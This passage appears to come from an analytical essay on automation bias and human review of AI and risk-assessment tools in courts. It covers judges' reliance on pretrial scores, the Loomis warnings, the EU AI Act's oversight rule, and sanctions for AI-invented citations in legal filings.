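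This fits Albright's suggestion that a recommendation lets a judge share the blame for a bad outcome. Esthappan goes further and concludes that judges use scores to justify harsh decisions, since being stricter than a score does not hurt them politically. The interviews are weak evidence for that. The judge in the case with the reluctant victim used the score to defend a lenient decision, and in the Utah trial the PSA led judges to release more people.

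Judges elsewhere reported using a tool much less. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 criminal judges and other officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new risk tool for sentencing. A sentencing judge usually has more time and information than a judge at a five-minute bail hearing, which may explain some of the difference.

Other people may also override a tool before the judge does. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) describes personal, professional and organizational reasons why pretrial officers override a tool's recommendations. Esthappan cites research in which court staff adjusted a tool's inputs until the result matched their own view. A judge who follows such a score is partly following the staff's view, and a count of the judge's overrides will not include the staff's earlier adjustment.

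### What people's own accounts can't show

Esthappan acknowledges that the interviews do not measure how the scores affected release decisions. The judges could describe only the influences they had noticed and were willing to mention. In the war crimes experiment, American judges' decisions varied with the defendant's character, but their written reasons never mentioned it. Some of the judges who thought aloud about counterfactual explanations gave conflicting accounts of how much they relied on the PSA.

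Surveys have the same weakness. Esthappan cites a 2019 national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores and 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16% usually decided in line with the recommendations without usually agreeing with the scores.

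This could mean that some judges defer to a tool they doubt, but it could also be a coincidence. The Dane County judge agreed with the PSA in 70% of cases without seeing it, and so could truthfully have said that most of their decisions matched it.

Interviews are more useful as a source of ideas to test. For example, if judges rely on scores more when they are rushed, they should agree with the tool more often on busy days. Busy days may also bring different kinds of cases, so the best test would be a trial like Dane County's, in which staff withhold the score in half of the cases. Researchers could then check whether showing the score changed more decisions on busy days than on quiet ones.

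### What lawyers say they need in order to check

For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, researchers at Princeton University interviewed 17 people in American public defense, which provides lawyers for defendants who cannot afford them. Most were current or former public defenders. Ten of the 17 had never used AI in their work, so many of their answers are hypothetical.

All 17 said that a person must verify an AI's output. Several thought that invented cases were easier to detect than misleading summaries of real ones. One research attorney asked a tool about the standard for ordering a mistrial, and it returned a decision in a case that had included a mistrial. But the decision was about a later trial and did not discuss the standard. A lawyer who only confirmed that the case existed would have missed the problem.

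The defenders were most interested in help with evidence, especially recordings. Some said they would search an AI transcript for a word and then listen to the recording at that point to check the transcript. This check, like clicking on a quotation in the Default Assistant, can't reveal a passage that the tool missed.

One defender described receiving 12 hours of video, of which about ten had nothing to do with the crime. A tool could direct her to the two relevant hours, but she would have to watch the other ten to confirm that they contain nothing that helps her client. If they contain one helpful moment and she watches one of those ten hours at random, she has about a 10% chance of seeing it.

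The paper therefore criticizes the instruction to verify everything. Checking the citations in a motion might take two hours, but checking whether a tool has flagged every important event in 200 hours of video could take weeks. A defender told to verify both would probably have time only for the motion. Another participant expected that people short of time would accept AI output at face value, and wanted rules that require a human check.

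Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025), in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, asked 22 legal professionals about tools for reading long documents. One prototype dimmed the less important words but left them legible. Ten participants preferred this to an AI summary, and four preferred the summary.

Those who preferred the dimmed text mostly wanted to see what the program had marked as unimportant. One complained about summaries, "I don't know what got left out." Their preference is consistent with the experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, in which highlighting saved law students time and one-sentence summaries did not.

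Others thought even dimming text was dangerous, because small words such as "must", "may" or "at least" can change a legal obligation. One participant said the prototype was useless for lawyers because they have to read every word. Another was pleased that it would spare him the first reading. Keeping the full text on the screen lets readers recover an omission, but they may not look for it if they are in a hurry.

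Participants also wanted answers linked to the exact passage they came from. Some tested a new tool by asking it questions whose answers they already knew, which any office could do. Swoopes and colleagues demonstrated the prototypes with academic papers instead of legal documents, and only the first participant tried them directly. The interviews are evidence of what lawyers want from a tool, but they did not test whether lawyers would catch more errors with it.

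### How the public judges human review

Public opinion could give courts a reason to review AI advice carefully. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants, who read about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions and judged how fair they were. The decisions were made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who considered an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say.

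Participants considered an algorithm deciding alone less fair than a human deciding alone. When a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, this gap disappeared overall. It closed completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

An abstract from the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics, ACLE (2025), describes an earlier version of the research, which had more than 4,800 observations. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one type of court and described the human's review as either thorough or brief. Someone who read only about a brief review had no thorough one to compare it with. A defendant who saw the judge spend half an hour on the previous case and one minute on his own might care a great deal about the difference.

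The insensitivity to effort is still surprising given the group's previous work. In Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, the gap between human and AI judges seemed to depend largely on beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness. People who value thoroughness should object to a cursory review. They may assume that any human judge will notice a serious mistake, though the experiments with wrong advice give this little support.

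Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. A court could win public approval by having a judge glance at each recommendation, and giving her more time would not increase that approval. The experiments measured only perceived fairness, so people might still react strongly to a wrongful decision they heard about. But the judges in Esthappan's study pointed out that the decisions that reach the news are mostly releases that went wrong. Public pressure is therefore more likely to make judges strict than careful, so the requirement for careful review has to come from elsewhere, such as appeals, audits or legislation.

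### Written warnings in Wisconsin

The best-known American ruling on risk scores relies on warnings. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges after police linked him to a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. His presentence report included scores from the commercial tool COMPAS, which rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because he could not see how the tool calculated the scores.

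In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider such scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. It also required a written warning in every presentence report that contains COMPAS scores. The warning has to state that:

- the company treats its method as a trade secret;
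- the scores rest on data about groups and cannot identify a particular high-risk person;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders as too risky;
- nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

The sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the Supreme Court gave weight to this. He may well have been right, but a judge's account of his own reasons is poor evidence of what influenced him. The requirement to give independent reasons has a similar weakness, because a judge can usually find other reasons for a sentence that a score has influenced.

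The warnings also leave the judge to guess how much to adjust a score. If a Black defendant has a score of 8 out of 10, the judge knows that some studies have found bias, but not whether a fairer score would be 7 or 4. The same warnings appear in every report, so they don't help her tell accurate scores from inaccurate ones.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested these warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They asked 878 Americans with jury experience whether to grant bail in a set of 50 past cases with known outcomes. The court's warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Simpler wording made no real difference, and neither did telling participants that the tool's predictions were not very accurate.

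The warnings affected decisions only when the researchers made the warnings much stronger, with prominent graphics, feedback on each case and payment for correct answers. People then followed the advice less, but mainly in cases where it was closer to the truth, so the stronger warnings produced under-reliance. The participants were not judges, and they decided about bail, whereas the Wisconsin ruling concerned sentencing. A judge who reads the same warning hundreds of times might also notice it less than someone who sees it once.

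A warning attached to a particular answer can influence people more than a blanket warning does, as the low-confidence labels did in the experiment with logic puzzles. Unlike a blanket warning, it can also help people tell a tool's right answers from its wrong ones, if the tool tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

### The European rule on human oversight

The EU AI Act also relies on people's awareness of automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can remain aware of this bias, understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. High-risk systems include those that help courts research facts and law or apply the law to a case, with exceptions for narrow or preparatory tasks. They generally don't include tools that private lawyers use to draft briefs.

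The duties were to apply to court tools from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27 postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as those in courts, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. No court has yet had to use a tool under these rules, so there are no results to study.

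A provider could meet the article's awareness requirement with a training video, but awareness alone may not be enough. Participants with jury experience in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment knew about the tool's weaknesses and made the same decisions. Other parts of the article are more promising, because a judge who can interpret an output and trace it to a document has a way to find a particular mistake.

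In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) examines the skills, motivations and biases that judges would bring to overseeing high-risk tools, and concludes that the task is too big for them alone. A judge sees one case at a time, so she might notice that a tool has overlooked a document in that case, but not that it overlooks the same kind of document in 5% of all cases. Somebody with access to many files would have to measure that rate and tell her.

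### Invented citations in filings and judgments

Lawyers already have a duty to check what they file. In Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association told them they must verify the output of generative AI. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* reports that American judges have issued more than 100 orders on its use, some banning it in court filings and others requiring lawyers to disclose it. One defender in the interviews called the disclosure orders vague because people disagree on whether spelling correction counts as generative AI.

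Rules like these have not prevented some serious failures. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were invented. He said he had used ChatGPT to improve his draft and then run it through other AI programs to check for errors, but had not read the result before filing it. The court refused to award the other side its legal fees because its lawyers had not noticed the fake quotations either.

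In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals canceled an order in a divorce dispute because it relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order, as lawyers often do for busy courts, and the trial judge had signed it. The appeals court fined the lawyer $2,500. The judges suspected that she had used AI but did not establish it.

Mistakes can also start in the court itself. In July 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion after a lawyer pointed out quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. Neals later told the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy, and that staff had released the draft before the usual review.

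The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of such incidents around the world. According to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, the list had 1,345 entries by April 2026, involving 803 people without a lawyer, 509 lawyers and 16 judges. These numbers show that people fail to check citations, even when their profession requires it.

The list can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. If 100,000 lawyers had filed work that contained AI-generated citations, 509 would be about 0.5% of them, and if 10,000 had, it would be about 5%. The list also includes only incidents that a court identified, so it misses fake citations that the opposing lawyer and the judge both overlooked. Growth in the list could mean that lawyers have become more careless, more of them use AI, or courts have started to look harder.

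The incidents also mostly involve cases that do not exist. Such an error is easy to prove once somebody searches for the case, while citing a real case that does not support the argument may look like ordinary bad lawyering. The public defenders considered misreadings of real cases the harder problem, and the audits found that legal research tools still make such mistakes. A court could estimate how common both kinds of error are by drawing a random sample of its filings and having trained readers look up every citation. The sample would also show how many filings had no errors, which lists of sanctioned lawyers leave out.
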